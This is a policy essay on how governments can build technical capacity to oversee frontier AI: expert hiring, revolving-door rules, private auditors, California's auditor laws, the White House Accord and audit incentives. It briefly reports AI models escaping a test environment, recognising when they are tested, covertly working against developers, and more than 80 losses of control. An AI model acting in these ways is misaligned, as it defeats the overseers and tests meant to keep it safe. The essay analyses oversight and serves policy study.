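H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual federal rules on recruitment and pay. Each could earn as much as the vice president's official salary, about $290,000. At that salary, all 15 would cost about $4.4 million a year, less than a quarter of the $20 million the bill authorises, so the limit on hires is tighter than the limit on money. Fifteen experts would be three for each of the five major American developers. Obernolte proposed removing the cap on hires and withdrew that amendment too. The Great American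 AI Act would also allow pay above the normal scale.

Even $290,000 is less than frontier companies pay, but Kratsios's "tours of duty" would ask researchers to give up the higher pay for only a year or two. Each researcher would bring up-to-date knowledge that the government would lose when they left, so a centre that relied mainly on short stays would need permanent staff to keep records, maintain tests and train newcomers.

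Fellowships bring in people paid by another organization, such as a university or a foundation. The Great American AI Act would require each temporary fellow who does AI work for an agency, and the head of the agency, to certify that the fellow will not perform "inherently governmental functions", which are decisions that only officials may make. A fellow could test a model but could not decide whether the government should restrict it. This rule would limit the influence of whoever pays the fellow, but it could also exclude the person who best understands the test from the discussion about restricting the model.

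H.R. 9363 would also let CAISI exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries the law treats as adversaries. Exchanges with UK AISI would be an inexpensive way to gain experience, and the two bodies have already agreed to share research and testing.

### Five ways to learn from industry

Moritz von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, compares five ways regulators acquire outside knowledge. The first in the table, a regulatory sandbox, is a scheme for trying out products under supervision, unrelated to the isolated computers that AI developers call sandboxes.

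| Method | Example | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox: companies test products under supervision with relaxed rules | Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, from 2016 | Officials see new technology early | Participants may get special treatment, and a programme can cost six figures or more |
| Secondment: staff move temporarily between industry and government | A Canadian scheme to bring in 50 outside leaders | Officials gain working knowledge | Short stays encourage a revolving door |
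| Expert panel | The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees | Cheap and quick to set up | Industry may dominate it, or officials may ignore it |
| Public consultation | Peru's energy and telecommunications regulators | Anyone can contribute | Well-funded groups do it best |
| Research partnership | Germany's Fraunhofer institutes | Contact lasts for years | The regulator may come to rely on its partner |

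Von Knebel recommends that governments use several methods at once, so that no single group controls what officials learn, and spend more on permanent staff. Without that spending, temporary help can leave a regulator more dependent on industry than before. The general principle is persuasive, but the examples come mostly from finance, energy and medicine, and the brief does not measure how much officials learned from any of them.

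Sandboxes suit frontier AI least because they work by relaxing rules for companies, and most governments have few rules on frontier models to relax. Expert panels are easier to adapt, but their value depends on who sits on them. The European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, which published its guidelines in 2019, had 52 members, only four of them ethicists. The group dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens, and critics accused it of ethics washing.

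### What recruits from AI companies bring with them

Someone who has helped train a frontier model knows which tests the company probably ran, which results would have worried its engineers, and what they might have left out of a report. The same person may own shares in the company, have friends there and hope to return. Friendships are harder to regulate than shares, because federal law already stops officials from working on matters in which they have a financial stake, so a recruit has to sell the shares or stay out of those matters.

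Having officials stand aside from cases involving their former employers solves less than it seems to when there are only five major developers. A former OpenAI engineer who avoids OpenAI's cases would still be judging its direct competitors, and any remaining loyalty to OpenAI could make the official too harsh on them.

Politicians can also reject experts because of where they used to work. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI after four days, reportedly because of his past employment. If every administration rejects people from the companies it dislikes, few people who have trained a frontier model will be left to hire.

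Von Knebel cites studies of the revolving door in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, so an official who hopes for an industry job may have a reason to be rigorous. Other evidence shows that commissioners who later joined industry became more favourable to it in their last year in office. Similarly, among drug reviewers, signs of leniency appeared in supervisors but not junior staff. Stricter revolving-door rules for senior officials than for testers would fit this evidence. CAISI could let former company researchers run tests and leave the final recommendation to someone with no recent tie to any developer.

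Von Knebel goes further, suggesting that governments consider a wait of at least two years before regulators can work for a company they oversaw. Federal law, by contrast, restricts how former officials may lobby the government but generally lets them take the job. A two-year ban would hurt recruitment more in AI than in most fields, because it would cover nearly all the obvious employers and technical skills go out of date quickly. The government could pay people during the wait, but at the highest salary under H.R. 9363, that would cost about $580,000 for each departing expert, which is expensive for a body with $20 million a year.

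### Borrowing experts who work elsewhere

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of experts to advise the AI Office. The Commission appoints up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of every company that provides AI models or systems and must publish a declaration of their interests.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's stricter tier. The second ground could help with efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. The AI Office may then demand information or evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. The panel costs far less than an equivalent permanent staff, but its members have other jobs, the independence rule excludes the people who know the companies best, and the Commission does not have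 to act on an alert.

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a similar role for US federally funded research and development centres. These are private, non-profit organisations that work almost entirely for the government under long-term contracts. The proposal names four with experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

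The Defense Department would choose centres to be outside assessors for the classified testing procedure that Trump's June order set up. The NSA and other agencies would still make the final decision. Federal agencies already buy cloud services similarly, with outside assessors checking security before an agency approves a service. The centres do not depend on money from AI developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

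An extra assessor would add time and cost to each review. The Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. A bigger weakness is that the centres depend on the government for those contracts, which would make it hard for them to resist political pressure from the people who award them. They could still catch an NSA technical mistake, and they would have little reason to favour Anthropic or OpenAI.

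The same organisation has also proposed a new research centre for the Commerce Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that the centre could recruit from the same pool as industry, which ordinary federal offices struggle to do. The centre would take longer to set up than a contract with an existing laboratory, but it could work for CAISI instead of the defence agencies.

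### Getting better evidence from developers

More experts will achieve little if companies can keep the important facts from them. The Great American AI Act draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks covering the models they use internally as well as those they release. They would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI by the same deadlines as under California's SB 53. Breaches could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would also require disclosure about AI systems that help build new models.

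What a reporting rule covers depends on how it defines an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require incident reports to the Homeland Security Department and let the department order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, but it excludes incidents during structured testing. The hack began in such a test, so the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report it.

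Government testing before release is voluntary in both the United States and Britain. Maria Cantwell, the Democratic senator likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release, according to National Law Review. The main objection to a compulsory government test is delay, because rivals overtake frontier models so quickly. The law could limit the delay by setting a short deadline, after which the company could release its model unless officials gave written reasons to stop it. The government would then have to employ enough testers to meet the deadline.

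Interviews with a company's staff cost little and can reveal how the company designed a test and what it left out. The AI Office has the power to hold these interviews, but neither H.R. 9363 nor the official summary of the Great American AI Act gives CAISI the same power.

Employees may also come forward themselves. The draft would bar AI companies from retaliating against staff and contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law. A worker who lost a job for reporting could get it back, with double the lost pay plus interest and legal costs. But many worrying events break no federal AI law, so an engineer who saw a model escape a test environment might be unsure whether the law protected a report about it.

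Automated evaluation could help a small staff keep up with frequent releases. UK AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so other governments do not have to build their own. The Great American AI Act would have the Energy Department and NIST set up shared facilities to develop automated, repeatable tests with the national laboratories. Running such tests on every new version of a model would be much cheaper than repeating a trial with human volunteers. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and developers can train models on tests they have seen. Testers would have to keep some questions secret, change them often and examine surprising results by hand.

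### Protecting experts from companies and politicians

Regular publication would make it harder for companies and the White House to suppress a test result. H.R. 9363 leaves publication to the director's discretion, which is weak protection after a year in which the administration told CAISI to stop publishing. Requiring a published summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, with the dangerous details removed, would be stronger. Companies might then be less willing to volunteer their models, which is an argument for making access compulsory at the same time.

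A public log of meetings would expose private lobbying of the kind that stopped the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experiments in 2019. Von Knebel recommends that regulators disclose every substantive meeting with companies and the topics discussed. They could also publish a table, as Peru's regulators do, showing which comments on a proposed rule they accepted or rejected, and why. H.R. 9363 would require CAISI's director to seek advice from companies, academics and nonprofits. The centre's annual report to Congress would have to cover its consultations with other government bodies, but not those with companies. A log would cost almost nothing, though some contact might move to informal settings where nobody keeps notes.

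The bill gives the director no fixed term, so the Commerce Secretary could dismiss one at any time. A fixed term alone would not prevent that. Trump dismissed James Comey as FBI director in 2017, less than four years into a ten-year term. Preventing dismissal at will requires a law that allows it only for misconduct or neglect, and American courts have become hostile to such laws. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The ruling left an exception for lower-ranking officers with limited duties and no policymaking power, which might cover the head of a testing centre. A director who could order companies to withdraw models would be much less likely to qualify, so Congress may find it easier to protect one who only advises.

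Stable funding is the hardest safeguard to provide, because Congress votes on most agencies' money every year. By 20 November 2026, talks on the 2027 budget had stalled with three weeks left before a deadline, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Temporary funding bills usually hold agencies at the previous year's level, which for CAISI would be $10 million. Fees from developers, as in the Great American AI Act, would make CAISI less dependent on annual votes but more dependent on a handful of companies. Congress could reduce both kinds of dependence by setting the fees in law, collecting them from all large developers and approving CAISI's budget for several years at a time.

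## Can outside auditors do the regulator's technical work?

A government that struggles to hire experts could license private organisations to check AI developers on its behalf. Officials would set the goals, such as a limit on the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. The licensed organisations would employ the specialists, design the tests and examine whether developers meet those goals. Financial auditing already works roughly this way, with private accounting firms checking listed companies' accounts under public supervision.

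### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea for AI in a 2023 paper and called it "regulatory markets". In their scheme, the government licenses several private regulators in the same field and requires each company to buy the services of one. Companies can compare regulators on cost and efficiency and switch between them, so a regulator gains by finding cheaper ways to check. The government judges the regulators by results and revokes the licences of those whose clients do too much harm.

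Dean Ball built on the idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), when he was a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, and at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. He argued first that a single government regulator would be a mistake. He worries less about political pressure from AI companies than from lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could all lose work to AI. A central regulator would give them one place to press for protective rules, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review what a model produces. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle these conflicts openly.

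Ball's practical objections are stronger. Overseeing AI will probably require using AI, and government agencies adopt new technology slowly. Congress also underfunds bodies that both parties support. He cites the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which relied on outdated computer systems. Companies may also hesitate to share sensitive safety information with an agency that could punish them, and sharing it with each other could bring antitrust suits. Ball therefore wants a neutral intermediary.

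CAISI's flat budget of $10 million a year fits the point about money. But the government used the same export control bureau's powers to block Anthropic's models in June 2026, so poor funding did not stop it from acting forcefully. Ball also concedes that the British and American testing institutes recruited able staff, and he does not see the shortage of experts as unique to government. Private verifiers would compete for the same few experts.

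His alternative works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private verifiers with technical credibility and independence from industry.
2. A developer can choose a verifier and ask for certification. The verifier publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. Nobody can sue a certified developer in tort, the law of negligence and other civil wrongs, over harm that users cause by misusing its models.
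4. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the verifier withdraws its certificate.
5. The commission reviews each verifier periodically and can revoke its licence. All the developers it certified then lose their protection.

Ball designed the collective penalty to stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier, because one client's disaster would expose all the others. He defends the legal protection by comparing AI to the telephone network, whose operator is not liable when a caller commits fraud.

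The protection does not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model. For example, Ball thought OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped a test environment and defrauded people online. The Hugging Face hack a year later was a similar case. The scheme therefore gives developers a strong reason to submit to audits about customer misuse and a weaker one to let auditors into their own laboratories.

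A voluntary audit scheme also lets the riskiest developers stay out. A company that expects to fail an audit loses nothing by not applying, since it would not have received the protection anyway. Hadfield and Clark avoid this problem by requiring companies to buy regulation.

### California's two auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that adopt part of this scheme. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a summary for state senators, lists Fathom as the source of one of them.

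The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That would probably include a check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 safety framework, but it might not include a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, unless the test was part of such a check.

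Auditors register by supplying information about themselves, including the standards they apply. The agency does not examine their competence first. Once registered, they must follow rules on independence:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
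- It may not assign someone who had a material role in the subject of the audit at the developer during the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after the audit, but lawmakers removed that rule.

The auditor gives its report to the developer, and the law does not require either of them to send the state a copy. The report must describe any deficiencies and any material gaps in the auditor's access. If someone complains about an auditor, the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

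SB 813 adds a voluntary credential on top of registration. An auditor can apply for state recognition as an independent verification organisation (IVO) with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must write the criteria, covering technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from the developer's control. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on its findings. It must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at any company.

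Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and SB 813 says so explicitly. Lawmakers also removed most of the legal incentive to hire one. An early draft made certification a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A later draft replaced this with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The final law says only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit. Mondaq (2026) calls that phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Fathom still supports a rebuttable presumption, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*.

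### Newsom's order and recommendations

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The table compares the statutory dates with those in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the registry of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
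| Ban audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Newsom also told officials to consult national experts on four stronger measures. The first was to place IVOs inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at reactors. The others were independent checks of companies' safety frameworks and risk reports, a "kill switch" for frontier models that an IVO would test regularly, and wider reporting of incidents in which a company loses control of a model. The order imposed no new duties on developers. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that Newsom had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

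Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the resulting report, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go well beyond the September laws. The state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. It would license IVOs, could revoke their licences, and would consider assigning them to developers itself. CalMatters reported that companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident.

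IVOs would also send the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). Officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could then challenge the order in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed, two limits missing from the June export controls.

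None of this binds anyone until the Legislature acts. Newsom wants lawmakers to pass his draft within 30 days, before he leaves office, Saxena reported in late November (*California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

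### Auditors in federal policy

The Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to hire outside auditors licensed by CAISI. A single federal licence would spare auditors from seeking separate approval in each state, but CAISI would have to assess the auditors as well as test models itself.

The White House chose a voluntary route. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI. Microsoft, one of the five major American developers in Tom's Hardware's count, is not on the list. The companies accepted four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine describes:

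1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

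After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced a timetable. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA (2026).

The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the text states that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". The law firm also warns that regular meetings to set shared standards could raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued several developers for allegedly agreeing to slow their work. In November, the Associated Press reported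 that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The administration can check the December dates, but each company's own board is responsible for the compliance review.

The FTC might be able to enforce part of the Accord, because it has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. It would have to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. The case would be fairly simple if a company falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, but much harder if it had hired a weak one. A promise to "aim" for a meeting is almost impossible to break.

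Even a successful case would have limited effect, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after such a violation. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the White House task force that oversees the Accord, so he would be bringing a case about a scheme he helps to manage. State attorneys general are more likely to sue. California's case against OpenAI already relies on the argument that the company misdescribed its safety practices.

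### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under the Accord and California's current laws, the developer does both. OpenAI made its first choices in the week California sued it, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire and linked them to the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would catch them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will help analyse models during training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so it is partly a consultant.

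These are serious research groups with no known record of going easy on OpenAI. The concern is what happens to an evaluator that displeases its customer, and there is evidence about that from other industries.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the borrower has usually paid for the rating, and before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities could choose the agency that offered the higher rating. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis. Bad forecasts of house prices caused some of those downgrades, so they were not all due to bias toward paying clients.

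An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat isolates the problem better. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly chose some of the factories for a different system, in which the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for one pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors.

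Verifiers have less financial reason to be honest in a market as small as frontier AI. Suppose a verifier has five equally valuable clients and finds a serious problem at one. If it reports the problem, it loses that client and a fifth of its business. If it files a false report, it keeps the client, but it loses its licence and all its business if officials find out. A verifier that cares only about money will be honest if the chance of discovery is above one in five. With two clients the chance has to be above one in two, and with one client the verifier has no financial reason to be honest.

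Ball wants several verifiers to compete, but with only five major developers, each additional verifier leaves the others with fewer clients. Competition could therefore make verifiers more dependent on the companies they examine. If officials assigned verifiers to companies, verifiers would no longer risk losing a client by reporting honestly, and even a small chance of being caught would deter them from filing a false report.

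The calculation treats the verifier as a single decision-maker, so it understates the incentive to be lenient. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned $52 million from it in 2000, less than 1% of its own worldwide revenue. By this reasoning the firm had almost nothing to gain from leniency, but the partners who handled Enron depended on the account much more than the firm did. In February 2001 a group of partners discussed Enron's risky accounting and decided to keep the client, noting that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. Enron went bankrupt that December.

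Public assignment is hard to enact. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law called for a study instead, and no such system followed. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposed a version for AI that would handle accreditation and funding independently of the developers.

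### Access and bad reports

OpenAI says its outside evaluators will receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Outsiders usually get far less. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* observes that private companies control most of the data and computing power an audit requires. But OpenAI's evaluators get their access through a contract, and a company can narrow that access or let it lapse. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access under the AI Act and fine a provider that refuses.

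California requires auditors to disclose gaps in their access, which helps because a developer that restricts an audit cannot then present it as complete. But the disclosure goes to the developer, and the public may never see it. The November recommendations would fix this by requiring sufficient access and sending full findings to the state.

An unfavorable audit report has few automatic consequences at present. Under the Accord, it goes to a committee of the company's board, whose members owe duties to the company and its owners. The committee could delay a release, but the Accord does not require it to. In Ball's scheme, the verifier could withdraw the certificate, which would end the developer's protection from lawsuits, but the developer could still release the model. Only the proposed shutdown power would let anyone stop a company that had decided to go ahead with a release.

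### Who checks the auditors?

Hadfield and Clark argue that the government can judge verifiers by outcomes without understanding their methods. This works when harm is frequent enough to count. Suppose one verifier's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lax rival's clients have a 5% chance. After five years, the careful verifier would have a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one a 77% chance, so officials could seldom tell them apart. Smaller incidents would be a better measure. OpenAI alone reported more than 80 losses of control to California, but officials can use such numbers only if every developer must report them the same way.

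Financial auditors needed a public inspector, so after Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which examines audit firms' work and can punish them. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors often select riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The board's 2025 budget was about $400 million, or 40 times CAISI's annual appropriation. AI auditing is a much smaller business, but under AB 1405 California's agency has no duty to inspect auditors routinely and has to wait for a complaint. Aviation regulators made a similar mistake by supervising Boeing's representatives too little.

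Regulators may also be reluctant to use their strongest penalty. A criminal conviction, which the Supreme Court later overturned, destroyed Arthur Andersen in 2002 and left four large accounting firms. Three years later prosecutors settled a tax shelter case against one of the four, KPMG, without a trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another firm. Revoking a verifier's licence under Ball's scheme would strip all its clients of legal protection, so a commission might hesitate too.

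Defenders of private verification have reasonable replies. Fathom argues that AI moves too fast and demands too much technical skill for government rules to keep up. Ball suggests limiting the proportion of a verifier's staff who come from the industry and requiring those who do to sell their shares. He also expects certification to be very valuable to developers that sell to banks and hospitals, which would give verifiers a reputation to protect. In most places companies now check themselves, so even a flawed verifier may be an improvement.

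A public body could also do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal to build a private assessment industry from scratch, suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. The case for private verifiers grows stronger as the number of developers rises, because a public body would need more staff for each new developer, and each verifier would have enough clients to survive losing one.

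### Which tasks a government can delegate

Regulators can more easily delegate a task to outside auditors when someone else can repeat it and get the same answer. The hardest tasks to delegate are those where the answer depends on how much risk the public should bear.

| Task | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run safety tests and try to break safeguards | Verifiers | A second team can repeat much of the work |
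| Check that a company follows its own safety framework | Verifiers | The work resembles ordinary auditing |
| Confirm that a shutdown mechanism works | Verifiers, with officials present at some tests | The result is visible |
| Assign verifiers to developers and inspect their work | Public body | The developer should not pick its own examiner |
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Legislators and officials | This is a judgement about values |
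| Order a company to halt a model | Officials, subject to the courts | The order has legal force and may be wrong |
| Investigate serious incidents | Public body | The verifier may have missed the warning signs |

The public tasks require fewer people than full regulation would, but those people need enough skill to tell a good audit from a bad one. If verifiers audited each of the five major developers every three months, they would write 20 reports a year. A public team that repeated five of those audits, chosen at random, would give each report a 25% chance of being rechecked. That is enough to deter the profit-motivated verifier with five clients, as long as the recheck always exposes a false report. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it should be able to repeat five audits a year if the law gave it the same access as the verifier.
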